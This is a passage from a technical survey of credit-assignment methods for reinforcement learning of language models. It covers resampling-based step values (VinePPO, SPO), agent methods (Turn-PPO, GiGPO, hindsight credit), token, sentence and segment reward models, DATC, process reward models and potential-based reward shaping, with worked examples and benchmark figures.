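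Estimating values at each step instead of each token also takes much less compute. Guo and colleagues use nine continuations per step, in settings largely copied from VinePPO, and cite an average of about eight steps for a solution to a MATH problem, which makes about 72 continuations per solution. Sampling nine at every token of a 500-token answer would take 4,500. Later continuations are shorter because more of the answer is already written, so the 72 together contain about as much text as 40 full answers.

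Even so, VinePPO beat PPO and other baselines on both GSM8K and MATH, in as little as a third of the running time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which suggests that it generalised better and memorised less. But the amount of sampling it needs grows quickly with the length of the answer. An answer of 23,000 tokens in 20 steps would need roughly 2.2 million tokens of continuations, and Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their tests on long reasoning because they considered it impractical.

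### How much a handful of continuations can show

Nine continuations give only a rough idea of a state's value. Each one is either right or wrong, so an estimate of a true value $p$ from $N$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, about 0.17 when $p=0.5$ and $N=9$. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates and contains the errors of both. For the addition in the example, which raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, the standard error of the credit is

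$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4}{9}}\approx0.23,$$

more than twice the true credit of 0.1. The estimate would have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time.

Reliably telling a 0.5 chance of success from a 0.6 chance takes about 385 continuations from each state, using a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The wrong division cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, and detecting that takes only 20 continuations from each state.

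Training can use much less accurate estimates because their errors average out over many answers. Guo and colleagues found four or nine continuations per state sufficient, and they argue that right-or-wrong rewards keep the problem manageable because the variance of a single score can't exceed 0.25. In the example, the unit conversion's true credit is 0. Nine continuations on each side would give an estimate with an error of about 0.19 in either direction, whereas a score for the whole answer gives the step −0.5.

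The credit for two neighbouring steps depends on the value estimate between them, so their errors are linked. If the estimate after the addition is 0.1 too high, the addition gets 0.1 too much credit and the division gets 0.1 too little, but their total is unaffected.

Resampling helps least on very hard problems. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts from some point, all nine continuations sampled from there will fail 91% of the time. If this happens both before and after a step, the step gets zero credit, even if it doubled the model's chance of success.

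### Fewer boundaries, chosen better

Estimating values at fewer points reduces the number of continuations needed. Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Guo and colleagues, cuts an answer into segments and estimates the value only at the boundaries between them. SPO-chain, the version for short answers, first finds the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9. Guo and colleagues call these tokens cutpoints because the answer could have gone another way there. SPO-chain starts a new segment after every fifth cutpoint, so it uses no continuations within stretches of predictable text, where the value would hardly change.

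One example is a word problem about selling timber. The model had to multiply the number of maple trees, 24, by $300, but it wrote 600, the number of pines, instead of 24. Its confidence was low at the digit 6, so that token was a cutpoint. Writing a 2 there might have made the step correct.

According to Zhang's survey, SPO cuts where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to another. But Guo and colleagues state that segments need not be complete in meaning, and a boundary can fall in the middle of a line.

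With RhoMath 1.1B, a small model first trained on worked solutions, SPO-chain reached 56.7% accuracy on GSM8K, against 45.7% for GRPO, and took less time than VinePPO to generate its training data. Placing a boundary every two cutpoints worked slightly better than every five. Placing one every 100, which leaves a short answer almost whole, worked much worse. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain roughly matched VinePPO using far fewer boundaries.

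Better value estimates explain only part of SPO's 11-point lead over GRPO. SPO also applies a mask that limits the update to the low-probability tokens in each segment. Without the mask, SPO-chain scored 55.0%. When Guo and colleagues added the mask to ordinary GRPO, which has no step values, its score rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. Either change alone therefore produces most of the gain, and step values add about three points when the mask is already in use. Much of the benefit may come from leaving predictable tokens out of the update, which takes almost no extra compute.

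### Trees that reuse their samples

SPO-chain and VinePPO discard their continuations after counting the successes. For long answers, Guo and colleagues built SPO-tree, which also trains on its continuations. The model writes six openings of 600 tokens for a problem, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, for 216 complete answers. The value of a complete answer is its score. The value of an earlier segment is the average value of the segments that branch from it. Its credit is its value minus the average for its siblings, the segments that continue the same text.

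The tree saves tokens because answers share their openings. If the last part of each answer also runs to 600 tokens, the tree takes about 155,000 tokens, whereas 216 separate answers of the same length would take about 389,000. The tree also provides more samples where they are most useful, with 36 finished answers for estimating the value of each opening segment and six for each second-level segment.

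Training on so many answers to one problem can make a model overfit to it. Guo and colleagues therefore spread the answers from each tree over eight rounds of training, with at most 32 per problem in a round, and use PPO's clipping to handle the older answers. Zhang describes a related method, TEMPO, which also branches at decision points but combines the averages from finished answers with its own intermediate estimates to reduce noise.

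Guo and colleagues compared SPO-tree with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They trained it with a 2,000-token limit and then a 4,000-token limit, and tested it under three limits on answer length on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Limit on answer length | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
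| 4K tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO is large under a tight token limit but shrinks to almost nothing as the limit grows. At 32K it is four problems out of 500, well within chance. So SPO-tree mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, and there is little sign that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. This fits the theory, since a segment that wastes tokens under a tight limit lowers the chance of finishing and gets negative credit even when the answer turns out correct. GRPO also ran without the mask in this comparison, though the mask had helped it a lot on GSM8K, so the tree probably contributes less than the table suggests.

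DeepScaleR, another team's model, started from the same base and was trained with GRPO on more data, with limits of up to 24,000 tokens. It scored 87.8% at 32K but only 53.8% at 2K. Guo and colleagues stopped at 4,000 tokens for lack of computing power, so it is unknown whether trees would still help when training at 24,000 tokens.

### Agents whose surroundings cannot be rewound

Finer credit matters more for agents than for mathematical reasoning, because a single score has to cover dozens of turns. Zhang cites experiments from 2024 in which PPO with one reward per episode failed to learn good multi-turn behaviour, while ArCHer, which adds a critic for whole turns, succeeded. But resampling is also hardest for agents. To continue a second time from turn 30, a trainer has to restore the files, databases and browser sessions to their state at that turn. A web page may have changed since then,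 a service may refuse further requests, and a human user won't reply in the same words twice.

A critic avoids the problem because it learns from attempts that have already happened. *Turn-PPO* (2025) brings back PPO's value network but applies it once per turn, treating the whole turn as one action. An attempt of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens then needs only 64 value estimates. Working in turns also lets GAE carry credit back over a longer stretch of the attempt. With $\lambda=0.95$, a change in value 100 tokens later adds less than 1% of its size to a token's advantage, so a token-level critic's estimates have to change almost immediately after a choice to affect its advantage much. In the turn-level version, a change 20 turns later still adds 36% of its size. On WebShop, a simulated online store, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Turn-PPO trained more stably than ordinary PPO and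 finished with better results.

The opposite choice is to keep a token-level critic and train it with more rewards. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) adds an intermediate reward at the last token of each turn, and GAE passes it back to earlier tokens. This requires a way to score each turn on its own. It also changes the training objective, because the model now maximises the intermediate rewards as well as the final one.

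How much a critic saves depends on how much time and compute it takes to rerun the environment. AgentPRM, which trains a critic to score each turn in tool use, coding and web navigation tasks, reports needing an eighth as many samples as training the same kind of model on resampled continuations.

GiGPO, a 2025 extension of GRPO, compares the steps that several attempts at the same task took from a situation they happened to share, so it needs neither a critic nor extra samples. Suppose four shopping attempts reach the same page of search results. Two open the first product, and both succeed. The other two search again, and one succeeds and one fails. The average outcome from that page is 0.75, so the step taken there gets +0.25 in each attempt that succeeded and −0.75 in the one that failed. Opening the product averages +0.25, and searching again averages −0.25. GiGPO adds each step's local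 advantage to GRPO's usual advantage for the complete attempt. It did better than GRPO on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

In the example, the same decision to search again gets +0.25 once and −0.75 once, because GiGPO scores it by the final outcome, which also depends on everything that happened later. Only more visits to the page would average out those later effects. If only one attempt visits a state, GiGPO has nothing to compare it with, so the method doesn't work for ordinary chains of reasoning, where two different texts never reach the same state. Two agents on the same web page may also have learned different things on the way there, so their situations may not match exactly.

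*GraphHCA* (2026) describes a successor, GraphGPO, that joins all the attempts at a task into one graph and scores each move by its progress along the shortest path. *GraphHCA* argues that GraphGPO and its predecessor both still evaluate an action by what happened to follow it, without estimating how likely the action was given the outcome.

### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, an idea from 2019, starts from that question. If successful attempts contain an action more often than attempts in general, the action probably helped. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the model takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $h(a\mid s)$ be the probability that it took $a$, given that the attempt later succeeded. For a right-or-wrong outcome, Bayes' theorem then gives the credit as

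$$A(s,a)=V(s)\left(\frac{h(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

In the wrong-division example, suppose the model makes that mistake in 30% of all attempts from this point, but in only 10% of the successful ones. The credit is $0.6\times(0.1/0.3-1)=-0.4$, as before, and calculating it doesn't require running the step again.

$h$ is hard to estimate. The 2019 version trained a separate model over all possible actions, which is difficult when an action is a paragraph of text. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces HCAPO, which estimates $h$ with the language model being trained. According to *GraphHCA*, HCAPO runs the model over the attempt a second time with the outcome in view. Zhang's survey says instead that a critic generates alternative continuations for each turn. The HCAPO paper itself says that the model verifies its earlier steps by its own reasoning,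 without an external model, which is closer to *GraphHCA*'s account.

The paper's main finding is that accurate values for individual steps are enough for good credit assignment, even with a simple normalisation across the whole group. It also describes two weaknesses. Small models may reason too poorly to judge their own steps, and a model never sees a prompt that reveals the outcome while it is acting, so the probabilities it gives under such a prompt may not match its real behaviour.

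Other methods use a separate judge to evaluate turns after the attempt has ended. *CriticSearch* gives a frozen language model the full record of a search and the correct answer, and asks it to rate each turn. C3, a 2026 method, has a language model estimate how the attempt would have ended if a turn had been replaced with some default action. The difference between the real outcome and this estimate is the turn's credit. All these judges share a weakness. An attempt may have succeeded by luck after a poor decision, and a judge that is given the outcome may rate that decision too highly.

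### Rerunning a choice and guessing its effect

A credit score can be a measurement of an action's effect or only a guess at it, depending on how the method obtained the score. Zhang's survey sorts the evidence into four tiers. The best evidence comes from restoring the exact state before an action, running both that action and an alternative, and comparing the outcomes under the same later policy and scoring. With enough repetitions, the average difference is the effect of the action. If the alternative comes from the model's own distribution, this difference is the advantage as the table defines it. Other alternatives give different quantities, so C3's scores depend on its choice of default action.

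Comparisons between recorded attempts that reached matching states, as in GiGPO, come next in Zhang's ranking. They measure an action's effect only if no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the outcome, and if the model sometimes took each action. Zhang ranks a model's account of what would have happened, which covers HCAPO and C3, below these comparisons. Plain predictions, such as a critic's, rank last.

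Hidden conditions can add noise to credit estimates, and they can also make even the sign of a step's credit impossible to determine. Zhang gives an abstract example, which could look like this in practice. An agent chooses between two search tools while a server is in one of two equally frequent modes, and the text never reveals which. Leftover state in the system leads the agent to choose tool A in the first mode and tool B in the second, and every attempt succeeds. A might work in both modes and B only in the second, so that always choosing A would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always choosing B. Or B might work in both modes and A only in the first, which would give B the same advantage. Both cases produce identical records, so no method that uses only the text, actions and outcomes can determine whether choosing A deserves positive or negative credit, however many attempts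 are recorded.

Feeding the opening of an answer back into a model as plain text may not exactly recreate the original run either, because the model's stored intermediate calculations and the state of its random sampler may differ from the first time. Zhang cites a 2026 paper by Matteson showing that this can add noise to credit estimates for tokens, and recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to measure the noise. VinePPO's estimates are therefore right on average for answers restarted from text, but not necessarily for the original run.

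The results for Turn-PPO show that a guess can still be good enough to train on, but higher scores after training don't establish that the credits were accurate. Zhang proposes checking them by restoring the environment for a sample of turns and comparing the estimates with real reruns. For small effects, this would take a lot of computation. Confirming that one turn halfway through a 131,000-token attempt raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 would take about 770 reruns of the second half, or some 50 million tokens.

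## Reward models that score tokens, sentences or segments

Estimating a step's value by sampling continuations from it requires a checker that can mark each continuation right or wrong. Training from human preferences usually has no such checker. The score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between complete answers, and these data don't record which part of an answer led people to prefer it. Researchers have tried to get finer scores either by splitting up the output of an ordinary reward model or by training a new one to score smaller pieces of text.

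### Token scores from unfinished answers

RED, a method from 2025, uses an ordinary reward model and splits its reward among the tokens. According to Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, each token earns the change in score when it is added to the answer. Token $t$ therefore earns $R_t-R_{t-1}$, where $R_t$ is the score for the answer up to token $t$. Suppose the prompt alone scores 1.0, and the scores after each of four tokens are 1.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 2.0. The tokens earn +0.2, −0.5, +0.2 and +1.1, which add up to 1.0, the final score minus the prompt's score.

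The rewards from token $t$ onward add up to $R_T-R_{t-1}$ because the intermediate scores cancel. This sum is the score of the whole answer minus a baseline, so the average gradient stays the same. RED uses the reward model as a critic here, which helps only if the score of an unfinished answer is a good predictor of the score of the finished one. A reward model trained on complete answers may not predict this well. For example, it may give a very low score to any text that stops in the middle of a sentence, even if the answer is good so far.

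Hu and colleagues compared RED with GRPO on Qwen3-14B-Base, after lightly training the model on example answers. They used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. The model's answers won 7.0% of the comparisons before reinforcement learning, 13.2% after RED and 37.4% after GRPO. This was a competitor's version of RED tested on a single model, so it is weak evidence of how well RED works when its own developers tune it.

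### Sentence scores with learned weights

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, take the same differences at sentence boundaries, but they train the reward model to produce them. A separate program finds the sentences, since a full stop can also be a decimal point or part of a line of code. The reward for sentence $i$ is $R_i-R_{i-1}$, where $R_i$ is now the score after $i$ sentences. The score of the answer is a weighted sum,

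$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(R_i-R_{i-1}),$$

and the usual pairwise loss fits this sum to people's choices between complete answers.

The method depends on unequal weights. If the score starts at 0 and rises to 1.0, then 1.5, then falls to 0.9 over three sentences, the sentence rewards are +1.0, +0.5 and −0.6. With equal weights of one third, the total is 0.3, a third of the final score. The intermediate scores of 1.0 and 1.5 cancel out, so training would never adjust them, and the model would be an ordinary response-level reward model. Qiu and colleagues therefore let the network learn the weights. A sentence gets more weight if the network's representation of the text up to that point matches its representation of the complete answer.

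After collecting terms, each intermediate score $R_i$ has the coefficient $w_i-w_{i+1}$ in the sum. The weights may well rise toward the end of an answer, because later openings contain more of the complete text. If they do, all the intermediate coefficients are negative, and training pushes those scores down in preferred answers. The model then learns to favour answers whose scores rise most in their last sentences. It can fit the preference data this way without identifying the sentences that readers liked.

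On RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts with one better and one worse answer each, the sentence-level model beat a response-level model by 2.7% on average. On the reasoning questions, it led the other models by more than 4%. All the models were trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the same data and settings. Accuracy was computed from the weighted total of the sentence scores, so it measures how well the model judges complete answers. For single sentences, Qiu and colleagues give an example in which the model scores two pieces of practical advice above a complaint about school.

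They then trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the answers. According to Qiu and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-V3 prefers the longer answer about 65% of the time. AlpacaEval also offers a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Opponent of the sentence-level method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
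|---|---|---|
| Response-level model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token-level model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Response-level model, scoring sentences | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence-level model, one total per answer | 55.8% | 53.4% |

With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. After controlling for length, the sentence-level method therefore does no better than tie with the response-level model, and most of its raw advantage probably came from longer answers. Controlling for length increases its advantage over the token-level model, because that model wrote even longer answers.

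### Segments cut where the model is uncertain

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each answer into segments, starting a new one wherever the next token was hard to predict. They measure this by the entropy of the language model's distribution over next tokens, which is high when many tokens are plausible. They reason that the start of a phrase is harder to predict than the rest of it. Their reward model scores each segment, and they train it so that the average of the segment scores agrees with people's choices between complete answers.

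PPO, however, maximises the sum of the segment scores. If an answer has five segments that score 1 each, adding a sixth that scores 0.2 lowers the average from 1 to 0.87 but raises the sum from 5 to 5.2, so training with PPO would encourage padding. Subtracting a typical score from each segment's score can make a weak segment lower the sum. Yin and colleagues found that typical scores vary with how far into the answer a segment comes, so they fitted the mean and standard deviation as functions of that position. They also divided each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, so a reward of 0.6 for a three-token segment becomes 0.2 per token.

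These details matter more than the choice of unit. On Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the segment method reached a length-controlled win rate of 31.1% on AlpacaEval. With no normalisation, or with one fixed mean and standard deviation, its win rate was between 17.3% and 20.3%, below the 27.1% reached with an ordinary response-level reward.

### Four units under the same algorithm

Yin and colleagues compared four units of text for assigning rewards. They trained a separate reward model for each unit, then used it to train Phi-3-mini with PPO. Their benchmarks included Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, for which they report win rates without length control. GPT-4 models judged the responses.

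| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% |

The segment-level reward has the best scores throughout, but the sampling error is about 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and 2 points on Arena-Hard. Its four-point gain over the response-level reward on length-controlled AlpacaEval is more convincing than its lead on Arena-Hard, where the response-level, sentence-level and segment-level scores are too close to rank with confidence.

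Sentence-level rewards scored higher than response-level rewards on the raw measure but lower on the length-controlled one, and their answers were 21% longer. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and a different judge, the lead of sentence-level rewards also shrank after controlling for length. Neither experiment gives good evidence that sentence-level rewards produce better answers of the same length.

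Answer length can also change which of two versions of a method ranks higher. When Yin and colleagues put each segment's reward on a single token instead of dividing it among the segment's tokens, the score on Arena-Hard rose from 34.0% to 39.1% and the average answer grew from 593 to 675 tokens. The same change lowered the score on length-controlled AlpacaEval by five points.

Token rewards gave higher length-controlled win rates than response-level rewards on two of the three models Yin and colleagues tested, although they conclude from the third, Phi-3-mini, that token rewards generally fail to improve on response-level ones. On Phi-3.1-mini, the rates were 19.4% for responses, 22.5% for tokens and 26.2% for segments. On Llama-3-8B they were 21.2%, 23.8% and 25.1%, and tokens also led responses by seven points on Arena-Hard. Segments did best on all three models, but their length-controlled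 lead over tokens on Llama was only 1.3 points. Sentence-level results are reported only for Phi-3-mini.

### Training at one level and rewarding at another

A finer reward could help because the reward model scores answers more accurately or because the policy gets more specific feedback. Yin and colleagues tested these explanations with two hybrids on Phi-3-mini. In one, the segment-level model gave a single score per answer, and the policy's win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval was 27.2%, almost the same as with the response-level model. The gain therefore seems to come from placing rewards within the answer rather than from more accurate scoring.

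The opposite hybrid scored segments with a reward model trained on complete answers. Its win rate fell to 14.4%, below the untrained starting point, and its answers shrank to less than half their original length. Qiu and colleagues tried a similar combination on Llama, rewarding each sentence by the difference between a response-level model's scores at the sentence's end and start. Their sentence-level method beat this combination in 76.5% of comparisons, or 59.5% after controlling for length.

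RED also takes its rewards from a model trained on complete answers, and it did badly in Hu and colleagues' rerun. The three failures involve different model families and training algorithms, so a plausible common cause is that these reward models score unfinished text poorly. Although the intermediate scores cancel, inaccurate ones still make each update noisy, as a bad critic's estimates do. Rescaling each segment's reward separately also breaks the cancellation.

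The result of Qiu and colleagues' reverse hybrid agrees less clearly with Yin and colleagues' result. Giving rewards at sentence boundaries beat giving the same model's total reward at the end of the response by 53.4% to 46.6% after controlling for length, a margin of about two standard errors. It also raised the reward model's own score faster during training.

### Dividing one score among sentences, then tokens

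Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-grained rewards can make training less stable. Human preferences are noisy and concern complete answers, so in their view deriving a separate reward for every token amplifies the noise. Their method, S2T-RLHF, keeps an ordinary reward model, divides its score among sentences, and then makes limited adjustments for the tokens in each sentence.

To estimate a sentence's influence, the program deletes one word and records how the reward and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) change. It does this for up to three different words. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector $v_i$, the direction in which a change of meaning would raise the reward most. The vector has one entry per dimension of the embedding but is fitted to at most three observations, so the estimate depends heavily on the regression's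 built-in bias toward small values.

The sentences then "bargain" over the reward. The method looks for positive coefficients $\beta_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i=\sum_j (v_i\cdot v_j)\,\beta_j=\frac{1}{\beta_i},$$

and gives sentence $i$ the share $u_i/\sum_j u_j$. If the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, $u_i$ is just the length of $v_i$, so two sentences with vectors of length 4 and 1 get 80% and 20%. A small network, which learns alongside the policy, then divides each share among the sentence's tokens.

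This design can't give a bad sentence in a good answer a negative reward, because all the shares are positive. In the right-angle case it can't even give that sentence a smaller share for being harmful, because the shares measure how much a sentence affects the reward, regardless of whether it raises or lowers it. Suppose deleting words from the 80% sentence raises the reward, meaning the sentence was hurting the answer. Its influence vector points the other way but has the same length, so it still gets 80% of the credit.

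Chen and colleagues tested S2T-RLHF only on Gemma models, with a 9-billion-parameter policy. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred it to ordinary response-level training by 53.0% to 36.5%, with the rest ties. It also beat a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and a token-only version by 48.6% to 41.6%, so the token-only version was the stronger of the two with this judge. The order reversed when a Gemma reward model was the judge, with S2T-RLHF beating the sentence-only version by 49.5% to 44.6% and the token-only version by 52.2% to 43.5%. These win rates are not adjusted for answer length, so longer answers may have influenced them.

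The evidence for greater stability is weaker. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average change in the training objective between consecutive logged checkpoints was 0.0113 for response-level training, 0.0062 for token-level, 0.0013 for sentence-level and 0.0010 for S2T-RLHF. The reported spreads, from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than any of these averages. In a late stretch of training, the four averages were between 0.007 and 0.011, again with larger spreads. By then the token-level model had drifted furthest from the reference model, as expected from Chen and colleagues' argument, but the S2T-RLHF model had drifted almost as far, and the response-level model had drifted least.

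### Token credit from the reward model's gradients

Hu and colleagues propose DATC, a different way to get token credit from an ordinary reward model. The reward model reads the complete answer and scores it once. A backward pass then shows how the score would respond to a small change in each token's embedding. DATC uses this to estimate how the score would have changed if the policy had written another token at that point. It makes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary and weights the estimates by the policy's probabilities to get $d_t$, the predicted effect on the score of making the chosen token more likely.

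With only two possible tokens, the formula becomes $d_t=2p(1-p)^2g$, apart from a constant scale, where $p$ is the probability of the token the policy wrote and $g$ is its estimated advantage over the alternative. At $p=0.5$ the credit is a quarter of $g$, and at $p=0.99$ it is about one five-thousandth. A token that was nearly certain gets almost no credit, whether $g$ is positive or negative, since an update can hardly make it more likely.

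DATC uses the credits to divide up the GRPO advantage $A$. Each of the $T$ tokens gets the weight

$$w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ keeps the weights between 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments. The average weight is 1, so the answer's average advantage doesn't change. In one bad answer, the model had named Google as the search engine that fits the initials P, D and A, and the token "Google" received a large weight and thus a larger penalty. As in S2T-RLHF, every weight is positive. A mistake in an above-average answer still becomes more likely, though its push can be as small as a quarter of the average.

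Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO on two model families. They ran DATC with three random seeds and report its standard deviation. The win rates are raw AlpacaEval figures with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the last column compares answer lengths late in training.

| Starting model | GRPO | DATC | DATC's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4% | 49.6% ± 1.1 | Shorter |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8% | 73.7% ± 1.6 | Longer |
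| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7% | 12.6% ± 0.9 | Shorter |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6% | 27.1% ± 1.3 | Similar |

DATC's answers were shorter, so longer answers probably don't explain its gains on the base models. On Qwen3-14B-Instruct, the gain is within one standard deviation, and Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, show the same. DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more computation than GRPO. It needs access to the reward model's gradients, and the reward model and policy must share a vocabulary.

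The most informative test kept each answer's set of weights but assigned them to tokens at random. On Qwen3-14B-Base, the win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO's. Unequal weights therefore don't help by themselves, and DATC's gain depends on which tokens get which weights. Human evaluators also preferred DATC's answers on this base model, as the judge model did. Seven evaluators chose the best of four anonymous answers to each of 120 prompts, and DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, a related gradient method called P2T 18, and RED 4.

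A method that follows the reward model's gradient more closely may also fit the reward model's errors more closely, which can lead to over-optimisation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Base, DATC's average reward-model score on new prompts was 11.8, compared with 4.6 for GRPO, but its AlpacaEval win rate was less than three points higher.

### Size, timing and missing labels

Yin et al. and Qiu et al. both argue that tokens are too small to judge, since a fragment such as "Brit" or "cod" means little by itself. Yet token rewards beat response-level rewards on length-controlled AlpacaEval for all three of Yin et al.'s models, though only slightly on Phi-3-mini, and DATC also assigns credit to single tokens. The timing of the judgment may matter more than the size of the unit. A left-to-right reward model has to score "Brit" before it processes the rest of the word, whereas DATC computes its gradients after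 the model has processed the complete answer.

Using the complete answer is not enough to improve on GRPO. P2T also uses gradients from the finished text to estimate the effect of replacing tokens, but its AlpacaEval win rate of 36.4% was no better than GRPO's. Unlike P2T, DATC accounts for which other tokens the policy was likely to write and for the direction of the update. When Hu and colleagues kept only the sizes of DATC's gradients and ignored their direction, the win rate fell to 1.5%.

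Sentences may be too large a unit if they mix good and bad material. "The tower, built in 1789, is in Paris" would get one score for a wrong date and a right city. But this can't easily explain the gap between sentences and segments in Yin and colleagues' comparison, because their sentence splitter also cut at commas, semicolons and colons, so it would have broken this example into three pieces. With the cutoffs that worked well, their segments averaged 10 to 22 tokens, about the length of a clause. The two units may have differed more in where they divided the text than in size.

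The best-supported explanation is the lack of labels for parts of answers, because methods that used a model trained on whole responses to score unfinished text did so badly. Fitting finer scores to whole-answer labels helps only partly, since many ways of dividing the credit fit the same choices between answers. Human labels for each part would remove some of that ambiguity. Yin and colleagues point out that such labels are hard to collect for summaries and conversation, because a single piece of text has no clear standard to meet, even though people can easily compare two complete answers. Step-by-step labels are more practical for mathematical derivations, where each line has a clear standard.

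## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, such as each line of a derivation. It reads the problem and the steps so far, and typically outputs the probability that the latest step is correct. Such scores could correct a common error in whole-answer training such as GRPO, which reinforces wrong steps in correct answers and discourages correct steps in wrong answers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, took a GRPO-trained model's answers to 500 problems from the MATH dataset and had another language model check each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. It judged 6.6% of the steps in correct answers to be wrong and 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers to be correct. These figures are approximate because the checking model may have made mistakes.

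### Where step labels come from

Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained early PRMs for mathematics on human judgments of the steps in model-written solutions. Lightman's team released PRM800K, a dataset with 800,000 step labels that covers only 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*).

Much of the evidence that PRMs work comes from using them to choose among finished answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to pick one of 1,024 answers to each MATH question. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the PRM's choice 62.6%. In this setting, the model that generated the answers isn't trained on the PRM's scores, so it can't learn to exploit them.

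*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with resampled continuations, the estimator that VinePPO later used during training. Each step's label is the share of continuations from that step that reach the known answer. A PRM trained on these labels can then score new solutions without further sampling. Training with PPO and this PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. These gains are relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much the step scores improved on a final-answer reward.

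Rahman and colleagues' method, ScalePRM, doesn't need the known answer. A 32-billion-parameter model checks each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides whether each step is correct. On 788 steps that the researchers labeled themselves, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

### Correct steps and useful steps

Human annotators judge whether a step is correct, while continuations measure how likely the model is to succeed after it. The two can differ, as they did for the unit conversion in the average-speed problem. A valid line of algebra can lower the chance of success by leading to a dead end, and a wrong line may barely lower it if the model usually corrects the mistake.

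The difference shows up on ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. In figures that Rahman and colleagues collected, a 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd model scored 31.5, and a model of the same size trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The two started from different networks, so the labels may explain only part of the gap. Rahman and colleagues also found that a verifier with access to the known answer tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. PRMs trained on its labels scored 66.4, compared with 67.5 for those trained on votes.

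Jia and colleagues showed that rewarding the chance of success after each step, instead of the change in that chance, can lead to a worse policy. For example, suppose a model already has a 0.9 chance of success and writes ten more lines that don't change it. The model would earn about 9 points for those lines if rewarded for the chance, and none if rewarded for the change.

### Why a change in potential is a safe bonus

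The theory behind this is older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a trainer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that gives a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

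With $\gamma=1$, let $s_1$ be the prompt, let $s_{n+1}$ be the finished answer after $n$ steps, and set the potential of every finished answer to zero. The extra rewards then add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_{n+1})-\Phi(s_1)=-\Phi(s_1).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel when the step rewards are added up, leaving a term that depends only on the prompt. This term changes the score of every answer to the prompt by the same amount, so the policy with the highest expected score stays the same, however bad the potential is. The potential must be equal for all finished answers, because otherwise it would add different amounts to their outcome rewards.

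If $\Phi$ is the model's chance of success, the extra rewards in the average-speed example equal the credits in its table. An accurate potential can therefore provide useful feedback at each step. Errors in the potential add noise but don't change which policy is best.

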